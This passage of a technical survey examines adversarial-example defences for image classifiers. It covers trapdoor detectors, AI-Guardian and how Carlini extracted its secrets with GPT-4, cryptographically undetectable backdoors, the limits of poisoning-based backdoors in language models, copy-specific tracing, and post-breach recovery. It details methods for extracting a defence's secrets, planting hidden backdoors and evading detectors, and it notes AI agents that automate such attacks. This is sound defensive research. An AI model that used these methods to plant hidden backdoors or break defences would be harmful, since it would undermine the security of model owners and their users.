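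The evidence about secret, changing subsets of neurons is less complete. Bryniarski and colleagues describe a detector that leaves out the same neurons when it records the signature and when it checks an input. They do not describe choosing a new subset for each input, and their attacker had access to the detector. A detector that used a new, secret subset each time would be harder to attack. The evidence for that version comes from the inventors' own MNIST test, in which about 40% of attacks still succeeded.

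The 2021 test also covered only one CIFAR-10 model. It did not include the traffic-sign or face models, or a detector that combined several trapdoors per label with changing subsets of neurons from several layers. Those versions might hold up better, but someone would have to show that they do, because the basic version also looked strong until an outsider attacked it.

### What a test costs

Carlini took two and a half hours to break the basic defence, from first opening the code to the final attack. He recorded his screen throughout and said the time was typical. Each of the CIFAR-10 attacks by Bryniarski and colleagues took only a few minutes to run on a single graphics processor.

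Testing the defence therefore mainly required an expert's time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) makes the same point about image defences in general, where the best test was usually for a person to write and run attack code for the particular defence. An AI agent that could do this work would let owners run such tests without knowing an expert.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents could attack image defences. The benchmark has 51 implementations of published defences, along with 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to write a program that produced adversarial examples within a fixed budget. The agent succeeded if those examples cut the defended model's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

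In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best agent on real research code used the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences, or 21%. It often failed before it reached the attack. It got 31 defences to run in the required form and obtained usable gradients for 22. It made a one-step attack work on 13 and a repeated attack on 11. When a defence produced misleading gradients, the agent never identified a fix.

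The agents also failed to break any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that did not exist in it. An expert can work around such problems, as Bryniarski and colleagues did when they converted the trapdoor model to PyTorch.

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported better results in the version published in July 2025. A combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones. The best single result they highlight on real code was 30%, with Claude Opus 4. The models might have seen published attacks on some of the defences during training, although giving an agent the attack paper had not helped much in the earlier tests.

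Even the weaker agents cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in March 2025. A full run took 24 to 56 hours on one graphics processor, or about 20 to 45 minutes per defence if that time covers all 75. An agent was therefore faster than Carlini when it succeeded, but it failed on most real code.

These results do not transfer directly to trapdoors. The benchmark measures the drop in accuracy, but a test of a detector should count the attacks that succeed at a fixed false positive rate. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so 37% probably understates what agents can do in 2026. In *Claudini* (2026), agents mostly recombined known ideas to develop attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper proposes such automated attacks as the minimum test for any new defence.

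Even as a minimum test, an agent's failure is weak evidence of security. Suppose that 90% of new defences are breakable and that an agent breaks 37% of those. After it fails on a particular defence, the chance that the defence is breakable is still

$$\frac{0.9\times0.63}{0.9\times0.63+0.1}\approx 85\%$$

A quick automated test can therefore save an expert an afternoon of work on a defence that fails at once, but the expert still has to test any defence that passes.

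## Deciding what must stay secret

Shan and colleagues wanted to plant weaknesses, called trapdoors, that are "easy to discover (and hard to ignore)", but the detector has to recognise an attack by something the attacker can't infer. These aims conflict because the training that draws attacks to a trapdoor also produces the activations that expose them, and an attacker who finds the trapdoor can study it. The owner has to decide which parts of the defence to hide, and judge whether someone who has the model could work them out anyway.

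### What an attacker can infer from the model

| What the owner hides | What an attacker with the model can still estimate |
|---|---|
| Trapdoor pattern | A rough substitute, by searching for one small change that gives many images the same label |
| Neuron signature | A close estimate, by averaging the activations of ordinary attacks |
| Layer the detector reads | Not the layer itself, but the signature at every layer |
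| Subset of neurons | Not the subset itself, but the signature of the whole layer |
| Alarm threshold | A rough value, by scoring ordinary images against the estimated signature |
| Detector | Its likely design, from published papers, and more from each visible rejection |

The trapdoor pattern is the least useful thing to hide. *Neural Cleanse* can sometimes reconstruct a hidden trigger from a trained network, and an attacker doesn't need the pattern anyway, because the detector compares activations.

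The layer and the subset of neurons are better secrets, because the owner can choose them after training, which leaves no trace of the choice in the weights. There are about 4 × 10<sup>43</sup> ways to choose 26 neurons from a layer of 512, but that number overstates the protection because an attacker can evade the detector without identifying the subset. About 40% of attacks did so in the inventors' own test.

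A fixed subset can also leak through the service's answers. If the service visibly rejects flagged images, each answer gives the attacker up to one bit, and about 145 bits are enough to identify one subset among 4 × 10<sup>43</sup>. A real attacker would need more queries, since most answers would be partly predictable. Choosing a new subset for every input prevents this gradual discovery.

### AI-Guardian and its secret permutation

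Zhu, Zhang and Chen (2023), in *AI-Guardian*, used a planted backdoor to restore the right label instead of flagging the attack. They noticed that when an image carries both an adversarial change and a backdoor trigger, the trigger usually determines the output. Their system therefore stamps a secret trigger on every image it receives to override the attacker's change.

With an ordinary backdoor, every stamped image would get the same label and the classifier would be useless. Zhu and colleagues instead planted a backdoor that swaps the labels according to a secret permutation *P*, in which each true label leads to a different output label. The owner also chooses a secret mask *M* and pattern *Z*, and stamps an image as follows:

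$$t(x)=M\cdot x+(1-M)\cdot Z$$

Here a mask value of 1 keeps the original pixel and a value of 0 replaces it with the pattern, the reverse of the convention for trapdoors. The network *f* learns to give an ordinary image its true label *y* and a stamped image the label *P*(*y*). The defended system stamps each incoming image, classifies it and reverses the permutation:

$$g(x)=P^{-1}\big(f(t(x))\big)$$

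Suppose *P* turns "truck" into "bird", "bird" into "ship" and "ship" into "truck". An attacker alters a truck image so that the network classifies it as "ship" when the trigger is absent. The system stamps the image with the trigger, which should make the network output "bird". Reversing the permutation gives "truck", the correct label.

Zhu and colleagues reported that this cut the average success rate of attacks from 97.3% to 3.2%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.9%, and prediction took 0.36% longer. They found that existing tools could not recover the trigger, but noted that the owner must keep it secure and that the method has no theoretical guarantee.

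Zhu and colleagues assumed an attacker who had the network *f* and could query the defended system and see its output scores, but did not know the mask, pattern or permutation. They argued that the trigger was safe because the owner stores and applies it on a server, which an attacker would have to hack.

Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, showed that an attacker could recover all three secrets without touching the server. On the inventors' released models for MNIST digits, 92% of his targeted attacks succeeded, which cut robustness from the claimed 98% to 8%, and accuracy fell to 0%. The attacks could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, a standard limit for MNIST. The inventors acknowledged that the attack worked. GPT-4 wrote all the attack code under Carlini's direction, though he believed he would have been faster on his own.

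The defence failed because the secrets affected things the attacker could observe. Every answer from the defended system depended on them, and the network had learned to respond to them during training. Carlini could therefore compare the network with the defended system and work out the secrets one at a time. He tested each step on 100 newly trained models and recovered the secrets exactly every time. Zhu and colleagues had tried tools built to find a trigger in a single model, which is a harder problem.

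Recovering the secrets took fewer than 800 queries per MNIST model. A limit on queries would have made this harder, but Carlini also developed an attack that never queried the defended system. It worked well, though not as well as his main attack.

Carlini found several warning signs in the original evaluation. The reported success rate was below 15% even when attacks could replace the central 90% of an image, and at most 30% when they could change each pixel by twice the full brightness range. An attacker with that much freedom can replace the whole picture, so the test attacks must have been faulty.

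He also cited 2019 guidelines he had co-written, under which the inventors of a defence that relies on a secret should show that queries cannot reveal it. Zhu and colleagues had not tried to extract their secret. They also had not defined the set of possible triggers, so nobody could calculate how hard the secret was to guess.

A trapdoor detector reveals less per query than AI-Guardian, whose secrets affect every score, because the detector's secrets affect only the alarm. But the trapdoor also shapes the network's weights, so an owner who gives attackers the model still risks exposing the secrets.

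### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works and lacks only a key. With digital signatures, for example, the holder of a private key can sign a message and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody knows an efficient way to forge one without the private key.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to show how a dishonest trainer could hide a backdoor. The first method works with any model. It treats one part of the input as a message and another as its signature, and changes the model's output when the signature is valid. Someone who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to notice the difference, but the signature check would be visible in the model's code.

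Their second method hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, an older technique in which a classifier first computes many values of the form cos(2π(*g* · *x* + *c*)), using random vectors *g* and random offsets *c*, and then learns only how to weight them. The dishonest trainer draws each *g* so that its product with a secret key *k* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding the key to the input then reverses the sign of every feature:

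$$\cos\big(2\pi(g\cdot(x+k)+c)\big)\approx-\cos\big(2\pi(g\cdot x+c)\big)$$

For example, if *g* · *x* + *c* is 0.1, the feature is cos(0.2π) ≈ 0.81. If *g* · *k* is 3.5, adding the key raises the sum to 3.6, and the feature becomes −0.81. When every feature changes sign, the classifier's total score also changes sign, and the label flips.

Without the key, a tester looking for a pattern in the vectors would see what look like ordinary random ones. Telling the two kinds apart would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem researchers have linked to lattice problems that they believe are hard even for quantum computers.

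Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built this backdoor with two standard Python libraries in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (September 2026). Their main model had 64 inputs and 1,200 features, and was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. The real key flipped 86.9% of predictions, while a random fake key flipped 48.9%. When the vectors had to match the key more closely, the real key flipped at least 99.8%.

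The result for the fake key suggests that the change was large for an adversarial example. If the fake key was the same size as the real one, a random change of that size left the label no more reliable than a coin toss. The real key did better by flipping almost every label.

None of six statistical tests found a significant difference between the backdoored and clean models. The tests also found none between two clean models. This second result shows only that the tests did not raise a false alarm, though Collins and colleagues present it as a check on the tests' power. They could have measured power by running the tests on a model with a poorly hidden backdoor. They also did not test whether the underlying problem is hard at these small sizes, or whether a tester who adapts each query to the previous answers could find the backdoor. They note that someone who used the same key repeatedly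 might leave a visible pattern in the service's logs.

### Cryptographic keys as a defence

In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) used signature checks to protect models. They placed a separate signature checker beside an unmodified image classifier.

One use is watermarking, which lets an owner prove that a model is theirs. The owner uses a secret key to assign wrong labels to 100 images, then signs each image. With valid signatures, the system gave all 100 of these labels. Without them, it gave 14% of these labels on a CIFAR-10 model and none on a model for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

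Another use is authentication. Users with a valid key got the CIFAR-10 classifier's normal accuracy of 92.3%, and users without one got 9.9%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. In this design, the user sends the private key to the service, which creates the signature. Signing the request on the user's own device, as is usual with digital signatures, would be safer because the key would never leave the device.

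These checks control who can use a model and help prove who owns it. They don't recognise adversarial examples, which an authorised user can still submit. They also work only while the model stays on the owner's server, because anyone with a full copy can remove the checker. The attractor method with a separate decoder has the same weakness.

### Whether a hidden backdoor can serve as bait

An undetectable backdoor would solve half of the trapdoor's problem, because the attacker could not infer how to recognise it. The other half is whether such a backdoor could also attract attacks. None of these papers tests this, so what follows is analysis rather than an experimental result.

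Standard attacks on a model with an undetectable backdoor must miss its trigger, and they would find natural weaknesses instead. If the attacks did lead to a trigger that works on almost any image, a tester could compute attacks on a few images, add the resulting changes to other images, and count how many labels flip. The count would be clearly higher on the backdoored model than on clean models. This would be an efficient test for the backdoor, which contradicts the assumption that no such test exists.

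The difficulty is clearest with signature checks. A signature is either valid or invalid, so an image with 511 of 512 signature bits correct gets the same response as one with none, leaving no gradient to follow. Ngo and colleagues found that even one wrong pixel kept their version from activating. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* reports that with an ordinary backdoor, by contrast, attacks tend to produce features like those of triggered images.

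The argument does not rule out that an attack might pick up a faint mark that differs from image to image and that only the owner's key can reveal. The test above would miss such a mark because the changes would not carry over between images. But none of the constructions described here produces one, and an attacker might erase it by slightly altering the finished image.

An owner might instead try to plant a rule that is easy to train but hard to infer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this is impossible when the rule enters the model only through the labels of training examples, as it does with a trapdoor. The paper is about malicious backdoors, so its "attacker" corresponds to the trapdoor's owner and its "defender" to someone trying to infer the trapdoor.

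The proof relies on the fact that a procedure which plants a rule from examples has also learned the rule from them. Let *V*(*x*) be 1 if an input carries the trigger and 0 otherwise. Suppose the planted backdoor fails to respond to a share ε<sub>1</sub> of triggered inputs and wrongly responds to a share ε<sub>0</sub> of the others. Anyone who runs the same training on an equally large set of labelled examples gets a copy *h* of the rule, with an error rate of at most

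$$\Pr[h(x)\ne V(x)]\le \varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0]$$

If 10% of inputs carry the trigger, ε<sub>1</sub> is 3% and ε<sub>0</sub> is 1%, the copy is wrong on at most 1.2% of inputs. By the same reasoning, training on labelled examples can't plant a rule that no efficient method can learn from examples.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules that had the same form but different secret keys. When the key was a single position, planting and recovery succeeded together as the number of examples grew. When the key made the rule as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

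The theorem assumes that the person recovering the rule has labelled examples of triggered inputs. Kaneko points out that someone with the weights may still lack these examples, which are hard to get when the trigger is rare or obscure. Someone planting a malicious backdoor can exploit that obscurity, but the owner of a trapdoor can't, because the defence works only if attacks find the trapdoor. Each standard attack on the model gives the attacker an approximate example of the trapdoor, which is why averaging a batch of these examples was enough to estimate the signature.

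The theorem does not cover secrets outside the model, such as a detector on a separate server or a subset of neurons the owner chooses after training. An owner who wants recognition to stay secret should therefore keep the secret outside the model. Even then, an attacker may not need the secret, because they can look for adversarial examples well away from the trapdoors.

### Replacing a compromised trapdoor

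The cost of resetting the defence after a leak depends on which secret the owner has to replace:

- **A new subset of neurons** costs almost nothing, and the owner can switch while the service is running.
- **A new layer** requires running stamped and ordinary images through the network again to record a signature and set a threshold.
- **A new trapdoor** requires training. For the face model with 1,283 trapdoors, 30 passes through the original data mean processing about 11 million images, before counting the stamped copies. The owner then has to check accuracy, recalibrate the thresholds and repeat the tests against informed attackers.

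An owner might reduce the training needed by making the network forget the old trapdoor and then planting a new one. Shan and colleagues tested the forgetting step, to simulate an attacker, but did not plant a replacement.

Signing keys are easier to replace than AI-Guardian's secrets. In the design by Ngo and colleagues, the checker is separate from the classifier, so the owner can install a new key without retraining. AI-Guardian's secrets are part of the network's training, so replacing them requires training a new network. Carlini's method could recover the new secrets too.

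After a defender replaces a trapdoor, an attacker with a copy of the old model can still compute adversarial examples on it and try them on the new model. The transfer tests by Shan and colleagues did not include two models with different trapdoors, so they don't show how often this would work.

Replacing the model is most useful when the attacker has learned a secret but can't get the new model. If the owner distributes the model, for example inside a phone app, the attacker gets each new version too and can run standard attacks on it and estimate the new signature. The owner has to train and test a network each time, while the attacker already has working code and may need only minutes of computing.

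## Tracing an attack to the copy it was computed on

An attacker who computes adversarial examples on one copy of a model often wants to use them against another. For example, a driver might experiment on their own car's camera system and then deface a road sign to fool other cars of the same make. If every copy carries a different planted artefact, the altered sign may show which copy the attacker used. The differences between copies may also stop the attack from working on other cars.

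### Three copies and three scores

Suppose a seller gives customers A, B and C copies of a classifier with different attractors, each tied to its own set of watermarks. An investigator finds three images altered to make a classifier label them "bird" and measures how strongly each image matches the "bird" watermark in each copy.

| Altered image | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Highest score | Model the attacker used |
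|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.21 | C | Copy C |
| Ship | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 | B | Copy C |
| Frog | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | B | Another company's model |

An investigator who always picks the copy with the highest score traces the truck attack correctly but wrongly traces the other two to B. Requiring a score of at least 0.15 would rule out B for the frog attack but not for the ship attack, because the original ship photograph happened to match B's watermark.

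If the investigator finds the original photograph and it scores 0.03, 0.16 and 0.02, the attack changed the three scores by 0.01, 0 and 0.10, which points to C. The investigator can't make this correction without the original.

### Giving each buyer different attractors

Zhang, Xu and colleagues developed copy-specific attractors to stop attacks from spreading between copies, and suggested tracing as a later use, in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (2021). The results below come from the version they published in 2023. They assume that a malicious buyer can send about a million images to their own copy but sees only the labels, not the weights. The buyer can show images to the victim's copy only once or a few times.

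The seller trains one classifier and adds a watermark decoder to it, using different secret messages for each buyer's copy. An attack drawn towards one copy's watermarks has little effect on a copy with different watermarks.

The table shows how many of the adversarial examples that fooled one copy also fooled another. All three attacks use only the model's labels.

| Dataset and attack | Separately trained classifiers | Same classifier, different attractors | Both |
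|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Boundary | 5.5% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 5.8% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10, GeoDA | 27.0% | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| Traffic signs, Boundary | 5.4% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Traffic signs, HopSkipJump | 7.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Traffic signs, GeoDA | 7.8% | 8.4% | 2.3% |

Attractors beat separate training in five of the six cases. Training another classifier took 3,800 seconds and 78 megabytes of storage per copy, while a new decoder needed no training and 2 kilobytes of storage. The decoder added 0.4 milliseconds to a classification that took 3.5 milliseconds. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.8% to 95.3% on traffic signs.

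These results depend on the kind of watermark. The decoder in the table uses quantization index modulation, which places attractors near almost every image. With spread-spectrum watermarks, 39% to 48% of the CIFAR-10 attacks also fooled another copy with the same classifier, a worse result than separate training gave.

The attacks may also partly explain the low rates. Like DeepFool, all three tend to stop just past the decision boundary, where a small difference between copies can restore the right label. An attacker could push the image further past the boundary before using it on the victim.

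### A separate tracer in each copy

*Sitatapatra* (2019) describes an early form of tracing, which gives models different activation rules and trains a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on 5,000 adversarial images to recognise which model each image came from. Attacks that made large, coarse changes were easier to trace.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, designed copies specifically for this purpose. Each copy adds the output of a small network, the tracer *T<sub>i</sub>*, to that of a shared classifier *C*:

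$$M_i(x)=C(x)+\alpha\,T_i(x)$$

The weight α is between 0.05 and 0.15 in the main tests. The tracer has to be easier to attack than the classifier, so that an attack on the whole copy acts mostly through the tracer. Fang and colleagues therefore trained a base tracer whose output changes sharply when they add faint noise to an image. They aimed for an angle of 75 degrees between the outputs with and without the noise.

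The training loss printed in the paper subtracts the cosine of this angle as a constant, which would have no effect on training. But tracing accuracy ranged from 31.8% to 98.0% as the angle changed, so the loss actually used probably penalised the distance from this angle.

Every copy uses the same base tracer with its outputs in a different order. An output that raises the score for "bird" in one copy might raise the score for "truck" in another. To trace an image, the investigator takes the two labels with the highest scores as the attacker's label and the original one. For each copy, the investigator then computes

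$$d_i=T_i(x')_{\text{attacker's label}}-T_i(x')_{\text{original label}}$$

and names the copy with the largest difference. If a truck has become a "bird" and copy 1's tracer gives 0.8 for "bird" and −0.6 for "truck", the difference is 1.4. If copy 2's tracer gives 0.1 and 0.3, the difference is −0.2, so the rule chooses copy 1.

Fang and colleagues tested this on five copies, with 1,000 successful adversarial examples for each setting. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. With α = 0.15, the rule identified the right copy for 90.2% to 98.0% of examples, depending on the network, dataset and attack. With α = 0.05, tracing accuracy fell as low as 70.0%. The larger weight reduced ordinary accuracy by at most 0.75 percentage points.

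### Tracing among more copies

Every extra copy is another chance for an innocent buyer to get the highest score. With ten copies of one CIFAR-10 model, tracing accuracy was still above 96%. The design allows at most *K*(*K* − 1) copies for *K* classes, or 90 for CIFAR-10, because any two orderings can agree in at most one position. Fang and colleagues suggest scrambling the tracer's input to allow more.

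The ten-copy result gives a rough range for 90 copies. Let *F* be the chance that one innocent copy scores below the true source for a particular image. If the innocent copies' scores are independent, as Fang and colleagues assume in their own estimates, accuracy with *m* copies is the average of *F*<sup>*m*−1</sup>. An inequality for averages of powers then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[F^{89}]\ge\big(\mathbb{E}[F^{9}]\big)^{89/9}\approx0.96^{9.9}\approx0.67$$

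Accuracy with 90 copies could therefore stay close to the ten-copy figure if the errors come from a few images that can't be traced correctly, or fall to about 67% if every image carries a small risk of error.

The overall accuracy also includes many attacks that would never have harmed another buyer. In one test with HopSkipJump, 892 of the 1,000 examples fooled only the copy they were computed on, and the rule traced all of them. An investigator could trace these without the rule by running each image through every copy to see which one it fools. Of the 108 examples that also fooled other copies, the rule traced 81, or 75%. The overall accuracy was 97.3%, but the 75% is the relevant figure for a victim whose copy misread a sign.

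This weakness varied with the attack. With another label-only attack, QEBA, 342 examples fooled other copies, and the rule traced 94% of them.

*Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* (Cheng, Min and colleagues, 2023) describes a related method that gives each copy a random mask as its watermark. This method is also meant to identify the compromised copy from the adversarial examples alone.

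### Buyers who combine their copies

Several buyers, or one buyer with several accounts, can attack the average output of their copies. Averaging preserves the contribution of the shared classifier but partly cancels the watermarks, which affect the attack in different directions. If *n* watermarks have equally strong effects in unrelated directions, their average effect is 1/√*n* as strong as that of one watermark, so averaging four copies halves it. The attack then relies more on the classifier's natural weaknesses, which every copy has.

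Zhang and colleagues tested collusion in their work on copy-specific attractors. They used a version of DeepFool and assumed that the colluders had already reconstructed the weights. The share of attacks that worked on a new victim's copy rose roughly linearly with the number of colluders.

Collusion also reduces tracing accuracy, which fell from 98.0% to 50.0% with two colluders in tests by Fang and colleagues. The researchers restored it to 97.5% by giving every copy its own classifier, trained to have different gradients from the others. This brings back the extra training that the shared classifier avoided, and the test covered only two colluders and six copies. The researchers also do not say whether naming either colluder counted as correct.

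Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023), in *Adaptive Attractors*, proposed a cheaper reply that keeps the shared classifier. They found that attacks tend to act mostly through the classifier when an image starts near a decision boundary. Their design therefore changes the decoder's weight with the gap between the two highest class scores:

- When the gap is below 0.2, the weight is as large as it can be without costing more than 0.5% accuracy on such images.
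- When the gap is large, the weight is just too small to change the label.
- Between these ranges, the weight is close to zero.

Suppose the classifier gives "truck" 0.95 and "bird" 0.03, a gap of 0.92, and the decoder's scores range from 0 to 0.4. A decoder weight of 0.92/0.4 = 2.3 could be just enough to tie the two classes, so the owner uses slightly less. As an attack changes the image and narrows the gap, the weight changes too, and the attack has to keep adjusting to it.

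The DeepFool collusion attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 15%, even with 40 colluding copies. The success rate of a collusion version of the Boundary attack rose more slowly than with fixed weights, but the attack could handle only ten copies on CIFAR-10 and eight on traffic signs, and the inventors could not tell whether the rate was levelling off.

Adaptive attractors also seemed to protect a buyer's own copy, where HopSkipJump's success on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.5% to 44.3%. But part of the drop may come from a limit the new tests put on how much an attack could change an image, because the fixed-weight figures match those in the earlier paper, which didn't have that limit. The inventors expect some attacks to cycle without converging, as the first informed attacks on neural fingerprints did. However, the tests didn't include an attack designed around the changing weight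 or measure whether adaptive attractors improve tracing.

### Replacing a model after its weights leak

Someone who can read a copy's weights can remove a separate tracer or decoder. Their attacks would then carry no trace of that copy and might work on every copy. After a copy's weights leak, the owner needs a new model that resists attacks computed on the old one.

*Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) introduced Neo, a system for this situation. Some of the same researchers had invented the trapdoor defence, which the paper lists among those broken by adaptive attacks. Neo addresses a narrower problem. The attacker has every leaked version and its filter, plus about 10% of the training data, but can only send queries to the current version.

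Neo trains every version from scratch on the same task, but adds unrelated images to the training data. In an object classifier, the training images labeled "truck" might include a set of stop signs. Shan and colleagues call these sets hidden distributions and create them with an image generator. Each label has its own set, and the sets differ between versions. An added term in the training loss makes the network process the hidden and ordinary images in similar ways, so that an attacker can't easily separate them.

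An attack computed on a leaked version fits that version unusually well. The filter takes the label *y* that the new version gives an input and looks for a leaked version with a much lower loss for the same label:

$$\Delta(x)=\max_j\big[\ell(F_{\text{new}}(x),y)-\ell(F_j(x),y)\big]$$

Suppose a leaked version labels an attacked truck "bird" with probability 0.999, and the new version does so with probability 0.80. The losses are 0.001 and 0.223, so the gap is about 0.22. A real bird might get probabilities of 0.98 and 0.97, which give a loss gap of only 0.01. With a threshold of 0.1, the filter would flag the truck and accept the bird. As with trapdoors, the owner sets the threshold at a percentile of the scores of ordinary images.

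Shan and colleagues also prove a result for a simplified case in which the two versions' outputs differ by a constant *D* near the attacked image. If the attack brings the leaked version's output within √γ of the target, the gap in squared error is at least

$$(D-\sqrt\gamma)^2-\gamma=D\,(D-2\sqrt\gamma)$$

With √γ = 0.1 and *D* = 0.5, the gap is at least 0.15. With *D* = 0.15, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees no gap. The versions therefore have to differ substantially near attacked images while agreeing on ordinary ones.

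Without the filter, an average of 86.6% of attacks that used leaked versions also fooled the next version, far above the 5% to 27% that Zhang and colleagues measured between separately trained copies. The attackers in the Neo tests had the weights and aimed at a chosen label, while those in the copy tests saw only labels. The comparison suggests that retraining alone offers little protection against a determined attacker with a leaked model.

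The filter let owners recover from 7 to 10 leaks on tasks that included face recognition and skin cancer diagnosis. Seven adaptive attacks typically reduced this number by less than one. Shan and colleagues counted a model as recovered if at most 20% of targeted attacks succeeded. At that limit, an attacker with five independent attempts would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. The filter's inventors ran these tests themselves. The filter also has to run each input through every leaked version as well as the current one, so after seven leaks each classification takes eight runs.

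The filter could also help trace an attack, because the version with the largest gap is the most likely source. But Shan and colleagues did not test this, and an attack computed on several leaked versions together could produce a large gap for all of them.

### A secret watermark in the pixels

*HoneyModels* (Abdou, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2022) uses a secret watermark to detect attacks on a model. A random key determines which pixels the watermark changes and how. The owner adds this pattern to some of the training images and gives them random wrong labels, so that attacks should tend to reproduce the pattern. The detector checks those pixels directly, whereas a trapdoor detector compares activations.

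In the main test, the pattern covered 10% of the pixels, and the owner stamped it on 30% of the training images. According to the abstract, the method can reveal 69.5% of adversaries, but that figure is the detector's overall accuracy on MNIST. The detector found 54.0% of attacks there, at a false positive rate of 14.1%. On CIFAR-10, it detected 50.5% at a false positive rate of 37.8%, and for Carlini-Wagner attacks it did much worse than guessing, detecting 18.9% at a false positive rate of 76.6%.

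It is unclear what these false positives were. The text describes a detector trained on ordinary and adversarial images, but the table's caption describes attacks on a marked model and attacks on an unmarked one. If the caption is right, the test was to trace attacks to one of two models, and the 56.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 was little better than guessing.

The attacks were also weak, since PGD and Carlini-Wagner took only five steps each. Abdou and colleagues say they evaluated adaptive attackers, but their results include no attack that tried to avoid the watermark. They did statistically compare attacks on marked and unmarked models and found that an attacker without the key would usually struggle to tell the two apart.

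### Forensic work in 2025 and 2026

Recent forensic methods trace other kinds of attack. *TracLLM* (2025) searches a language model's input for the malicious text that caused a wrong answer. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) traces unsafe code suggestions to the poisoned training samples that caused them, and reports strong results even against attackers who know the forensic system. Both start from a set of texts that the investigator can examine, whereas someone tracing an adversarial image may not have the model it was computed on.

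*NeuroTrace* (2026) detects adversarial examples from records of how activations pass through a network. It presents the method as best suited to offline work such as forensic analysis, because recording the activations takes time. It also states that its tests do not cover a fully adaptive attacker.

A thief can also copy a model by training a new one on its answers. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes an earlier method, HoneypotNet, which plants a backdoor that activates only in such a copy. This can help an owner show that someone copied the model, but it doesn't identify who computed a particular adversarial example.

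### What would count as evidence

A tracing rule needs a "none of these copies" result. Fang and colleagues' rule always selects the copy with the highest score, so it would implicate a buyer even if the attacker had used an unrelated model. Testers should include attacks computed on unrelated models, on substitutes trained on a copy's outputs, and on several copies combined. They should report how often the rule implicates an innocent buyer, counting only attacks that fooled someone else's copy.

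Even a low rate of false matches can be too high when there are many buyers. Suppose one of *N* equally suspect copies is the source, the rule matches the true source with probability *h*, and it matches each innocent copy with probability *f*. The chance that a matching copy is the source is

$$\frac{h}{h+(N-1)f}$$

With 1,000 copies, *h* = 95% and *f* = 1%, a matching copy has only an 8.7% chance of being the one the attack was computed on, because about ten other copies would also match. If two independent images match the same copy, the chance rises to about 90%. A second image with the same alteration would add much less evidence, since whatever caused a false match on the first could also cause one on the second.

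An investigator would also need to show that the evidence survives normal handling. The road-sign example involves paint, weather and a camera, but Fang and colleagues tested digital images that went straight from the attack to the tracer.

The seller could also frame a buyer, because it has every copy and can compute an attack on any of them. If the seller deposited a fingerprint of each copy and the tracing rule with an independent party before any dispute, it could not change them later, but it could still make a false example. The investigator would therefore need separate evidence, such as logs of the many queries that an attack requires.

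A correct match identifies a copy, but its buyer may not be the attacker, because the buyer may have been hacked. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021) tries to identify the attack algorithm and its settings as well as the model, which could help connect several incidents. But anyone can download the standard attacks, so knowing which one was used does little to identify the attacker.

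## Comparing a claimed detection rate with robust classification

A reader can sometimes tell, without running an attack, that a claimed detection rate is implausible. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that anyone with a detector robust to every attack within a budget ε can use it to build a classifier robust to every attack within ε/2. The classifier may be far too slow to use, but researchers have measured robust classification for years, so a reader can still compare the implied accuracy with the best known results.

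### From a detector to a classifier

The proof treats the classifier and its alarm as one system. The system is robust on an image *x* if it labels *x* correctly without flagging it, and if it either flags or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε. Its robust accuracy is the share of images that meet both conditions.

Given a possibly altered image *x̂*, the new classifier works as follows:

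1. Run the system on *x̂*. If it raises no alarm, output its label.
2. If it raises an alarm, search all images within ε/2 of *x̂* for one that the system accepts, and output that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the system is robust on *x* and the attacker has moved the image by at most ε/2. If the system accepts *x̂*, the label is right. If it flags *x̂*, the search must find something, because the original image is within ε/2 of *x̂* and the system accepts it. The search may find a different image *x*′, but the triangle inequality gives

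$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon$$

The system correctly labels every image it accepts within ε of *x*, so its label for *x*′ is also correct. The new classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is therefore at least the system's robust accuracy at ε.

A circle of radius ε around a photograph of a truck illustrates this. The system either flags each point inside the circle or labels it "truck". The attacker can move the image up to halfway to the edge. A smaller circle of radius ε/2 around the altered image still contains the original photograph and stays inside the outer circle, so any accepted point in it has the label "truck". For example, if a single pixel has brightness 100 and ε is 8, the attacker might move it to 104. The search then covers 100 to 108, all within 8 of the original.

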